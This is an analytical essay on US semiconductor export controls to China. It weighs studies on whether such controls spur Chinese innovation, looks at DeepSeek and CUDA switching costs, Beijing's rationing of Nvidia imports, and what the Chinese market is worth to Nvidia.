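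The most persuasive evidence that export controls backfire comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports with possible military uses. The draft rule covered 77 categories of product, but officials removed 18 of them from the final version after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products still on the list with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

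Affected firms imported 89.5% less of the controlled products from the United States and 55.4% less overall, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers applied for 361% more patents related to the controlled products, but from a very low base. The figures imply a rise from about one such application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11.

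These results have some weaknesses. The two groups of importers may have differed from the start, because officials chose which products to remove partly by how useful they were to the military and whether China could buy them elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the rise in patents remained but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also identified the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. Some of those suppliers may have won their customers because they had already invented a replacement, which would exaggerate the average response.

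Affected firms also had 3.4% lower sales and 5.7% less capital than the comparison group. They were trying harder to innovate, but their sales hadn't benefited through 2013. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the inventions eventually made the firms more productive.

### What happened to firms on the Entity List

The Entity List is closer to the current controls, but findings on its effects conflict. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compares 182 listed Chinese firms with unlisted firms that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality using citations from later patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, while the other listed firms patented more by some measures.

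Among unlisted firms, Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in fields whose technology the sanctioned fields used, and fell in fields that depended on the sanctioned ones. This partly agrees with the study of the 2007 rule, in which domestic suppliers also invented more. Investors also seem to expect suppliers to benefit. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that when Washington listed a Chinese company, its Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.48% more than expected. The clearest sign that restrictions backfire is therefore among the restricted firms' suppliers.

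The evidence on research spending is less clear. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that research intensity at listed firms rose by 16.58% in the following year. But research intensity is usually the ratio of research spending to assets or sales, so it can rise because a firm shrinks. Hayakawa and Yang examined manufacturing and information technology companies on China's stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. They found that listed firms' assets fell by about 6% while their research spending didn't change significantly.

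A 6% fall in assets raises the ratio by only about 6.4%, so it would explain less than half of Hu and colleagues' result. They also found that research spending itself rose, though Hayakawa and Yang object that this estimate doesn't correct for how Washington chooses which firms to list. Hayakawa and Yang's own study follows firms for only about a year after listing, which is probably too short to detect a new chip or production process.

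The effects of export controls may well change over time. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied listed companies between 2010 and 2017. They found that controls reduced innovation at first but pushed firms to do more of their own research in the long run. This fits the pattern needed for a control to backfire, an early loss followed by a later gain, but more research doesn't guarantee that the gain will outweigh the loss.

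Patent counts can also mislead. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), which covers 2,891 Chinese manufacturers, reports that restricted firms applied for more patents but that patent quality fell, mainly in state-owned firms and in fields that Beijing's industrial policy doesn't favour. Semiconductors are a favoured field, so the quality of chip patents may have fallen less. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% in restricted fields, relative to applications at the European and international patent offices. The companies may have been inventing as much as before, since companies file fewer patents in countries where they expect to sell less.

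Listed firms look worse off when measured by sales and employment. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36% in a sample of 149 listed firms. These firms didn't get the extra revenue that is supposed to make a ban backfire. Their revenue per worker also fell, whereas Hayakawa and Yang found that income per worker rose.

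The sample includes only firms that reported their finances for at least three years after being listed, so it leaves out any that closed soon after. On the other hand, a listed firm could move its business to a new company that isn't on the list, and Albertson and colleagues couldn't track this. The average firm in the sample had only 637 employees, so the sample is a poor guide to Huawei.

None of these studies directly tests the chip controls introduced in 2022. Those controls restrict sales to the whole country, so there is no unrestricted group of Chinese AI companies to compare with the rest. A better test would compare similar products. If Chinese toolmakers improved faster in machines that the US restricts than in similar machines it does not, and had not done so before the controls, the case that restrictions speed up China's chip industry would be much stronger.

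### A model in which only strict controls backfire

Even if export controls stimulate Chinese innovation, moderate ones might still be worthwhile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls accelerate innovation in the rival country and very lenient ones let evasion continue. The most effective controls in the model combine calibrated enforcement with compliance costs that companies can manage.

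A much simpler model shows how strictness alone can produce a backfire. Suppose China wants to import 10 units of compute, and the United States withholds a share s of them. China loses 10s units now. Later, Chinese chipmakers produce ks² more units than they would have without the control, where k measures how strongly the industry responds. If both periods matter equally, the net reduction in China's compute is

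10s − ks²

The response depends on s² because a mild restriction lets most customers stay with Nvidia. Few of them will pay to rewrite their software for a domestic chip. A full ban makes everyone switch, and the domestic chips improve faster as more people use them. This table uses invented values of k:

| Share withheld (s) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net reduction, strong response (k = 12) | 1.75 | 2 | 0.75 | −2 |
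| Net reduction, weak response (k = 4) | 2.25 | 4 | 5.25 | 6 |

With a strong response, the best policy is to withhold about 42% of the chips, and a full ban leaves China 2 units better off. With a weak response, a full ban is best. Controls on chipmaking machines make k smaller, because more customers and money can't increase chip output much without machines. k is also smaller if the government would have financed the industry anyway, since the ban causes less of the growth.

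The case for a middle course depends on China's response growing faster than the restriction. If the later gain were 12s instead of 12s², every control would backfire, and if it were 4s, the strictest control would be best. Someone who recommends selling China some chips but not the best ones therefore needs evidence about how the response changes with strictness.

Hayakawa and Yang compared listed firms whose suppliers could obtain licences case by case with firms whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial. Research spending didn't change significantly in either group. The less restricted firms built up inventories, and the more restricted ones received larger subsidies. These findings don't support the idea that stricter controls lead firms to do more research, but they cover only the short term.

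A rough calculation suggests how much extra domestic production would offset a ban on chip exports to China. Suppose Washington withholds the equivalent of a million H100s a year from 2026 to 2030, or 5 million in total, and Chinese companies find no other substitutes. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents and thinks it could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030. If output doubled every year, the five-year total would be about 27 million. The ban would leave China's total supply unchanged if 5 million of those, a little under a fifth, were made only because of it.

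That amount is possible, so the backfire argument is worth taking seriously. But most of the extra chips would arrive in 2029 and 2030, and Epoch AI's forecast assumes that China's memory makers expand very quickly. If memory is still the bottleneck, extra customers and subsidies for Huawei will do little to raise chip output unless they also speed up memory production at CXMT.

### DeepSeek and the argument from efficiency

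A shortage of chips could also push Chinese developers to write better software. This argument became much more common after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model built on V3, a month later. R1 performed close to the best reasoning model OpenAI had released at the time. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips at a cost of about $5.6 million.

Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 chip, for China after the 2022 controls. It did AI calculations about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek reportedly compensated by improving how it divided the work among the chips. DeepSeek's model also used only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word or word fragment it processed, which reduced the calculation needed.

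*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article published that January, which argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. But DeepSeek's results were weak evidence about strict controls, because the H800 was a powerful chip and Washington didn't restrict it until October 2023. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million cost also covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, staff or chip purchases.

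Other developers can use efficient methods too, especially when the inventor publishes them, as DeepSeek did. Suppose an American company has 100 chips and a Chinese company has 10. If the Chinese company finds a way to get four times as much work from each chip, its 10 chips can do the work of 40, and the American lead shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold. If the American company adopts the same method, its 100 chips can do the work of 400, and its lead is tenfold again.

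The Chinese company is still better off than before. If building a dangerous model takes the work of 30 ordinary chips, the company can now build one. Greater efficiency therefore weakens a control meant to keep China below a fixed level of ability more than it weakens one meant to preserve a relative lead.

Later evidence suggests that efficiency makes compute more valuable but doesn't replace it. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, nearly 80 times as many chips as it used to train V3, although many of them may run models for users rather than train new ones. Moonshot expects the loss of its overseas computers to delay its next models considerably, which suggests that better software can't make up for the lost chips.

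It is also uncertain whether the controls caused the improvements in efficiency. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to compression, cheaper inference and similar subjects after the 2022 controls. They also counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and by 0.012 per project associated with the United States.

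This timing is suggestive, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls and didn't offer it in China. Chinese developers would have had a reason to turn to open models even without the chip restrictions. Developers with plenty of chips also want to save money, and efficiency was improving quickly elsewhere too. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

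### Whether selling older chips holds back Chinese rivals

If a ban helps Chinese chipmakers, selling China slightly older American chips might hold them back. This policy has been partly tried, because Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 until October 2023 and the H20 from early 2024 until April 2025.

Chinese investment didn't noticeably slow while these chips were on sale. SMIC's capital spending rose from about $4.5 billion in 2021 to $6.4 billion in 2022 and $7.5 billion in 2023, and was still about $7.3 billion in 2024. Much of this went to older kinds of chips, so the totals are only a rough guide to investment in AI chips. Huawei was obtaining millions of Ascend dies from TSMC through shell companies, and Beijing created its third chip fund in May 2024, when Nvidia was allowed to sell the H20 in China. Chinese companies and the government might have invested even more without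 competition from Nvidia, but they clearly weren't counting on access to its chips.

Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, is mixed evidence that restrictions speed up China's chip industry. Most of its growth came before Washington restricted Nvidia's H20. Quarterly revenue rose from about 26 million yuan in early 2024 to 1.1 billion in early 2025, then to almost 1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025, after the restriction. Cambricon may have gained some of Nvidia's customers, but R1's popularity had also increased demand for all AI chips.

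Investors didn't seem to fear American competition much either. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Nine days later MetaX, another Chinese AI chip designer, listed in Shanghai, and its shares closed at nearly eight times their offer price. First-day prices in Shanghai are often extreme, so the jump is better evidence of investors' enthusiasm than of MetaX's prospects.

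Selling older chips to China can hold back Huawei only if a large share of them replace chips Huawei would otherwise have sold, and in 2026 that share appears to be low. The policy would make more sense if Huawei had unsold chips. Even then, Beijing could protect Huawei by blocking the imports, as it did with some of the H200s that Washington had approved.

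## Whether an American firm could keep the Chinese market

The lost-market claim assumes that Nvidia would lose its Chinese customers even if Washington let it sell them any chip. Those customers might come to prefer domestic chips, or Beijing might stop them from buying American ones. Huang mostly argues that customers won't want to leave Nvidia, while his opponents mostly argue that Beijing will make them.

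### Why Amodei expects Nvidia to lose China

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's main argument against selling chips to China is about timing. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that developers will very likely build AI capable of shifting the balance of power within those years. He makes the lost-market claim in a footnote, where he says he would oppose sales even if such AI were much further away, because America can't get China "addicted" to its chips.

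The footnote is important because the case for selling chips to China depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it is two years away, it hardly matters who supplies China's chips in 2036. If it is fifteen years away, a decade of Chinese dependence on Nvidia might give Washington useful influence, and a policymaker could reasonably want to sell. Amodei's case for refusing under long timelines therefore works only if China would never become dependent. His only evidence for this is that China is determined to build its own industry.

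FDD's *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips* (2025), a letter to the Wall Street Journal, argues that the hope of making China dependent on American chips ignores Communist Party doctrine, which calls for "indigenous and controllable" technology. Beijing can act on this doctrine because it decides which chips may enter the country and can tell the largest companies what to buy. If it uses that power consistently, Nvidia can sell only what Chinese chipmakers can't yet supply. Those sales would help Chinese AI where it was weakest, and would end when domestic supply caught up.

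Beijing had been funding domestic chips since 2014, yet Nvidia still held about 95% of the Chinese market before the American controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing's determination was not enough to displace Nvidia while Chinese companies had no good alternative.

### Huang's case for competing

Huang told Patel that developers care most about the installed base, the number of machines that can already run their programs. Nvidia has several hundred million processors in use, and every large cloud company offers them, so software written for CUDA can run almost anywhere. CUDA is also well tested, so when a program fails, its author can usually assume the fault is in the new code and not in the "mountain of code underneath". Each new developer adds software to the platform, which gives customers another reason to buy Nvidia's chips.

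Huang compared this to x86, the family of processor designs in most personal computers, and ARM, the family in nearly all phones. Programs built for one don't run directly on the other, and both have outlasted many rivals. But Apple moved its Macs from x86 to its own ARM-based chips in about three years from 2020, using software that translated old programs. It could do this because it controlled the computers, the operating system and the programming tools. A large organisation can sometimes move ordinary customers off a platform they would rarely leave by themselves.

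Huang also argued that America should lose the market in competition if it has to lose it at all. Trying would be the obvious choice if it cost nothing, but Chinese companies would keep the chips they bought whether or not Nvidia kept the customers. Suppose a few years of sales would bring America benefits worth 6 and do its security 10 units of harm, and that lasting Chinese dependence would be worth another 20. If q is the probability of lasting dependence, selling is worthwhile when

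6 + 20q > 10

so q must be above 20%. These numbers are invented. If the harm were only 5, selling would be worthwhile even with no chance of dependence, and if it were 30, selling would be a mistake even if dependence were certain. Whether Nvidia can keep the market therefore decides the policy only if the harm falls somewhere in between.

Amodei evidently thinks the harm would be very great. He compares selling chips to spread American technology to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Anyone who accepts that comparison can oppose the sales without claiming that American firms will lose the Chinese market anyway.

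### What it takes to leave CUDA

A company that moves a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's has to change several layers of software:

1. **The model code.** Developers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, which describes the calculations without tying them to one chip. If the framework supports the new chip well, this part may need few changes.
2. **The kernels.** These are small programs that carry out each calculation on the chip. Nvidia supplies fast ones for common operations, and leading developers write their own for the rest. A fast kernel depends on how the chip arranges its memory and calculating units, so engineers often have to write a new one.
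3. **The number formats.** If the new chip can't use the same compact numbers, engineers have to convert the model's parameters and check that its answers haven't got worse.
4. **The communication software.** Nvidia's library for moving data between chips is called NCCL. Huawei has its own library and lays out its networks differently, so engineers may have to divide the model among the chips in a new way.
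5. **The testing.** Engineers compare the two versions and trace any difference to the model, the kernels, the compiler (the software that translates code into the chip's instructions) or the chip itself.

The Russian news report *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) observes that this kind of software matters more as the Chinese market splits among several suppliers. A company that buys from Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba may have to do much of the work three times.

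Even converted code that works may run slowly. Huang said that when Nvidia's engineers help an AI laboratory improve its code, the model often runs 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Those laboratories already knew Nvidia's chips well. If a Huawei chip has half the rated speed of an Nvidia chip, and a hurried conversion reaches only half of that, the company needs four Huawei chips to match each Nvidia one.

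Moving a finished model is much easier than moving its training. To run a model, engineers need only the calculations that produce an answer. They can check the moved version by sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the results. If a server fails, another copy of the model takes over. Training also requires kernels that work backwards through the model to adjust each parameter, and it requires keeping thousands of chips synchronized for weeks.

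Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, an eight-chip server running a finished model would stop about once every nine months. Small calculation errors can also build up during training and spoil the result without stopping the run.

### Who can afford to switch

The cost of rewriting software depends little on how many chips a company owns. Suppose rewriting costs $20 million and each new chip saves $4,000. Switching from Nvidia then saves money overall only for a company with more than 5,000 chips. A university with 200 chips would save just $800,000 on chips and should stay with Nvidia, while an internet company with 100,000 would save $400 million on chips, far more than the cost of rewriting.

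At recent prices, though, Huawei's chips don't save buyers money. Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 for an H200, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian article from December 2025. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT has since reached about $37,000, and the chip has half the H200's total processing performance. Per dollar, the H200 offers about 2.7 times as much processing performance and 1.6 times as much memory bandwidth. At those prices, Nvidia would probably win most sales in open competition even if CUDA didn't exist. Huawei might have to cut its prices if H200s were freely available, but it has no reason to while it can sell everything it makes.

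Nvidia's price advantage may not last. Patel pointed out that Nvidia keeps about 70% of its revenue as gross profit, so a rival chip can be worse and still be worth buying. If Nvidia charges $100 for hardware that costs it $30 to make, a company that spends $60 on hardware for the same work can undercut it. Huang replied that the firms that help design custom chips take margins of about 65%, leaving their customers little to save. His answer is fair for American custom chips, but Huawei could accept much lower margins if Beijing wanted it to.

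American developers show that the largest customers can switch chips. Anthropic runs its models on chips from three companies. Google does most of its AI work on its own chips, called TPUs. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia but writes many of its kernels in Triton, a language that can also produce code for other chips. It also has deals with AMD and is developing its own accelerator.

Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said it accounted for all the growth of Google's and Amazon's chips. He said Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic early, when Nvidia wasn't ready to, and Anthropic used their chips in return. This explanation supports the claim that American firms will lose the Chinese market more than it supports his own, because it implies that a rich backer with chips to promote can move a leading developer away from Nvidia, and Beijing and Huawei could do the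 same with a Chinese developer. China's market also has a few very large buyers, some of which, including Alibaba and Baidu, design their own accelerators.

AI may make switching even easier. Patel suggested that models should become good at writing kernels, because a computer can quickly check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. Huang said Nvidia already uses AI heavily for this. If Huawei's engineers can do the same, CUDA's lead in finished software will matter less each year, though someone will still have to find the faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together.

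### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

In the April 2026 interview, Huang said that if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". DeepSeek released its V4 model that month and said it had adapted it for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. This is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer can make a large model run on domestic hardware, but not that the model runs only or best there. Patel had argued that people could run an open model on any accelerator, regardless of which one its developer preferred.

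But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still rely on Nvidia's chips to train their models, according to the same report. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study of the published parameters of leading Chinese open models that found numerical patterns suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. This evidence is indirect, but it agrees with earlier statements by American officials. When Washington restricted overseas rentals in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

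Chinese companies are therefore switching first for running finished models, where switching is easier, and later for training. Baptista and Pan report that in the first half of 2026, shipments of accelerators other than graphics processors (the type Nvidia makes) rose by nearly 80% and overtook graphics processors in China for the first time. Huawei and three other Chinese companies supplied 95% of them. Customers who bought these chips had to use software other than CUDA, so many have now done at least part of the work of switching.

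Some of that work will remain useful even if American policy changes. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had opened the development of CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, to outside programmers. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes the Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang, who thinks many inference tasks don't need high-end chips. He expects Nvidia to face tougher competition as developers adapt their software, even if Washington later relaxes its restrictions. Global Times, which published the article, is a Chinese state newspaper that tends to report progress towards self-reliance, but the argument is sound, because programmers who have learned Huawei's tools will still be able to use them when the H200 becomes legal.

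### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia

On December 1, 2026, Huang told members of Congress that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei "a protected home market", according to The Business Times' *'I take full responsibility'*. But removing American restrictions would not necessarily expose Huawei to competition. Washington has removed some of them twice since 2025, and both times Beijing limited what Chinese companies could buy.

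The first case was the H20, which Washington allowed Nvidia to sell in China again in July 2025. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s. Chinese authorities then told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, citing security concerns, and Nvidia halted production, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. A packaging company was left holding thousands of finished dies.

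Later that year Beijing barred China's major technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips more generally. In *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng took this as a sign that China was confident enough in its own chips to stop depending on American designs. Chinese companies seem to have been less confident. After Trump allowed H200 sales in December, they ordered more than two million, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, ServerNews reports. Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed. The officials also considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

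Washington approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional committee figures cited in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Beijing let in far fewer. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

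By leaving those chips in storage, China gave up computing power equal to about two-thirds of that of the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese buyers wanted the chips. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. A government that gives up so much computing power during a shortage is probably serious about self-reliance. It may also have been holding out for a concession in trade talks, such as access to better chips.

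CUDA can give Chinese engineers a strong reason to want an H200, but they can't import the chip if customs blocks it. This is the main weakness in Huang's comparison with x86 and ARM, which kept their customers largely because those customers were free to keep buying products built on them.

Beijing's rationing of American chips also supports the last step of the lost-market claim. Beijing admits some of them for training, where Huawei is weakest, and favours domestic chips for inference, which reserves the rest of the market for Huawei. Under those terms Nvidia will sell few chips in China, but they will be used where they add most to Chinese AI.

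Nvidia stopped these shipments in November, while Huang was briefly out of his job. The interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why Nvidia stopped them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said China had already refused most of the deliveries by then.

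### Nvidia's share, from 95% to "zero"

Huang often says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China* reports that he said so in October 2025 and added that Nvidia's forecasts assumed no sales there. In a 2026 interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, he said the share had "dropped to zero" and that American policy had "largely backfired".

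Outside estimates differ from his and from one another. IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% for all of 2025, according to Dünya's Turkish-language article *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor*. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about 40% for the same year.

| Who gave the figure | Period | Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | about 95% |
| IDC | 2025 | 55% |
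| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% |
| Huang | October 2025 | 0% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | about 8% |

Huang may have been counting only new sales of licensed data-centre chips, which would explain part of his disagreement with IDC. By that measure, zero was roughly right for some months, but not for the quarter that ended in October 2026, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products, which include the H200. At $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 H200s. Those sales were only 2% of Nvidia's revenue, so "zero" is a better description of China's importance to Nvidia's finances than of what Chinese data centres were installing.

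Senator Elizabeth Warren has also disputed the claim, citing a Culper Research report which alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the company's 2026 financial year, through smuggling and Southeast Asian intermediaries (Quartz, 2026). Culper is a short seller, so it profits if Nvidia's shares fall. Huang has an interest in his figure too, because a total loss makes the controls look more costly.

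Whichever figure is right, the fall doesn't show that Nvidia would have lost the market anyway. Nvidia held nearly all of it until Washington banned its best chips, and Beijing began discouraging purchases only after Chinese companies had seen how suddenly Washington could cut them off. Without the controls, Nvidia might have stayed far ahead for many more years.

The claim that American firms would lose the Chinese market anyway may therefore have been wrong in 2022 and right in 2026. Huang can fairly say that the controls helped cause the loss. But a policymaker who is now deciding whether to allow sales has to consider what Beijing will do next, and its treatment of the H20 and H200 suggests that it won't let Nvidia regain its old position.

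### Cars, phones, trains and aircraft

When Patel brought up Tesla and Apple, Huang replied that Nvidia is "not a car". Trains and aircraft are also useful comparisons, because the state has a large say in what customers buy in those industries, as it does with AI chips.

| Product | Main buyers | Can Chinese companies match it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Households | Yes, often for less money | Foreign brands lost much of the car market |
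| Smartphones | Households | Largely | Apple kept a substantial minority share |
| High-speed trains | The state railway | Yes, after foreign firms shared technology | Chinese trains replaced foreign ones |
| Airliners | Mostly state-owned airlines | Not yet | Boeing and Airbus still supply most of the fleet |

Chinese brands' share of passenger-car sales in China rose from under 40% in 2020 to about 65% in 2024, largely because they moved to electric cars faster than most foreign companies. Drivers can change brands whenever they buy a car, as Huang said. But policy had already helped Chinese companies with batteries, the most important component of an electric car. For several years until 2019, the government in effect limited its electric-car subsidies to vehicles with batteries from approved Chinese suppliers, which kept out South Korean competitors while China's CATL grew. Tesla still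 sold more cars in China in 2024 than in any earlier year, so a company can lose share for years while its sales rise.

Apple has done better in China than Patel's comparison suggests. Chinese companies sell most of the phones there, but Apple had 13.9% of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, slightly more than a year earlier, according to *Kínai mobiltelefonok* (2025), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság. Huawei had 18.1%, leading the market for the first time in four years. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from TSMC's best chips in 2020, and its phone business collapsed soon afterwards, which left Apple with less competition for expensive phones. Controls on chipmaking machines could help Nvidia in the same way by limiting how many accelerators Huawei can make, but only if Beijing let Nvidia sell in China.

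High-speed trains are the clearest case of planned displacement. In 2004 China's railway ministry invited foreign companies to supply trains on condition that they shared technology with Chinese manufacturers. Kawasaki, Alstom, Bombardier and Siemens took part. By 2017 state-owned manufacturers were selling the railway a train of their own design, the Fuxing. The foreign companies' only customer in China had wanted to replace them. Nvidia isn't in quite the same position, because it sells finished chips and doesn't teach Huawei to design them or SMIC to make them.

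Aircraft are the best evidence that Beijing's determination isn't enough to replace foreign suppliers. China set up Comac in 2008 to build large airliners, and the state owns the biggest airlines. Comac's C919 didn't enter commercial service until 2023. Comac delivered about a dozen of them in 2024, when Airbus delivered 766 aircraft worldwide. The C919 also depends on engines from a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. Airlines need engines that run safely for tens of thousands of hours, and manufacturers take decades to learn how to make them.

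Those engines have given Washington the kind of influence Huang hopes chips will bring. Washington suspended engine exports during a trade dispute in 2025 and allowed them again about a month later. But each suspension gives Beijing another reason to finish its own engine. According to The Korea Times, the financier Louis-Vincent Gave described Nvidia's strategy as an attempt to "hook" China and then have power over it. Chinese officials can read such remarks, and a customer who knows that the seller wants power over it will look harder for another supplier.

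Boeing also lost many Chinese orders as relations between Beijing and Washington worsened, but mostly to Airbus, because no Chinese manufacturer was ready to fill them. Chinese buyers of AI chips have no large European supplier, which gives Nvidia some protection until Huawei can meet demand.

In all four industries, foreign companies kept most of their business until a Chinese manufacturer could make a good enough product. State control of purchasing then made displacement faster and more complete, as it did with trains. Switching costs probably slowed displacement, but they didn't protect foreign suppliers for long once good domestic products existed and the state was determined to buy them.

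AI chips, like aircraft engines, are extremely hard to manufacture. Unlike engines, they need no safety certificate, and a data centre can make up for slow chips by using more of them. Huawei's accelerators are already good enough for much inference, and Beijing is reserving that business for them. Nvidia could probably sell China large numbers of training chips for several more years if both governments allowed it, but China's chip shortage makes it hard to tell how much of that demand comes from loyalty to CUDA. That will be easier to judge when Huawei has chips to spare and Chinese developers are free to choose.

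## What giving up the market costs the seller

If Nvidia is going to lose China anyway, refusing to sell there costs it only the sales it would have made in the meantime. Those sales could still matter to the United States if Nvidia needed them to stay ahead of Huawei. People who argue that it does say that Chinese revenue pays for research, that Chinese orders spread fixed costs over more chips, and that if America lost Chinese developers, it would eventually lose customers in other countries too.

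### How lost sales could weaken a chipmaker

A company spends billions designing a chip before it sells one, and each further chip costs comparatively little to make. *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness*, an essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that a company cut off from China loses profits it would have spent on developing its next generation of chips. Those chips then sell less well, which leaves even less money for research. ITIF calls this a possible "death spiral". The company also loses feedback from Chinese customers, while its Chinese competitors get more of it.

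The argument about scale is that a seller that loses sales has to spread its fixed costs over less revenue. Suppose a company has $40 of fixed costs for every $100 of sales. If it loses a third of its sales, roughly China's share of the world chip market according to ITIF (2023), the same costs come to $60 for every $100 of remaining sales. It then has to charge more, earn less or cut research. ITIF adds that Chinese rivals would gain scale at the same time and could lower their prices.

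ITIF also answers the lost-market claim by arguing that even if China will one day supply itself, American companies could first earn many years of revenue that would otherwise go to Chinese companies. It is doubtful that AI chip revenue would otherwise go to Chinese companies in 2026. Huawei sells everything it can make, so Nvidia's sales take little from it.

Chip companies help fund this work. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association among donors of more than $10,000 a year. It also lists Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls.

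### What China is worth to Nvidia

The research argument is hard to make for Nvidia because the company earns so much elsewhere. The figures below cover the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Most come from Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), and those for payments to shareholders come from Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

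| | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 115.8 | 100% |
| Revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong | 11.05 | 9.5% |
| Licensed Hopper chips, included in the line above | 2.4 | 2.1% |
| Operating expenses, including research | 9.2 | 7.9% |
| Operating income | 77.5 | 66.9% |
| Share buybacks and dividends | 28.1 | 24.3% |

Licensed chips were less than a quarter of Nvidia's Chinese business. The other $8.65 billion presumably came from gaming cards, networking equipment and other products that need no licence, and perhaps from chips that Chinese companies installed abroad.

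If Nvidia lost the whole $11.05 billion in revenue and replaced none of it, it would lose about $8.3 billion of gross profit at its 74.8% gross margin. Operating income would fall to about $69 billion, still more than seven times what Nvidia spent on research, sales and administration together. Cutting those expenses in proportion to revenue would save about $0.9 billion. Nvidia could avoid the cuts by reducing payments to shareholders by 3%.

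The effect of scale is also small. Nvidia's operating expenses would rise from $7.90 to $8.80 for every $100 of sales. Its manufacturing costs might not change, because TSMC's factories have other customers.

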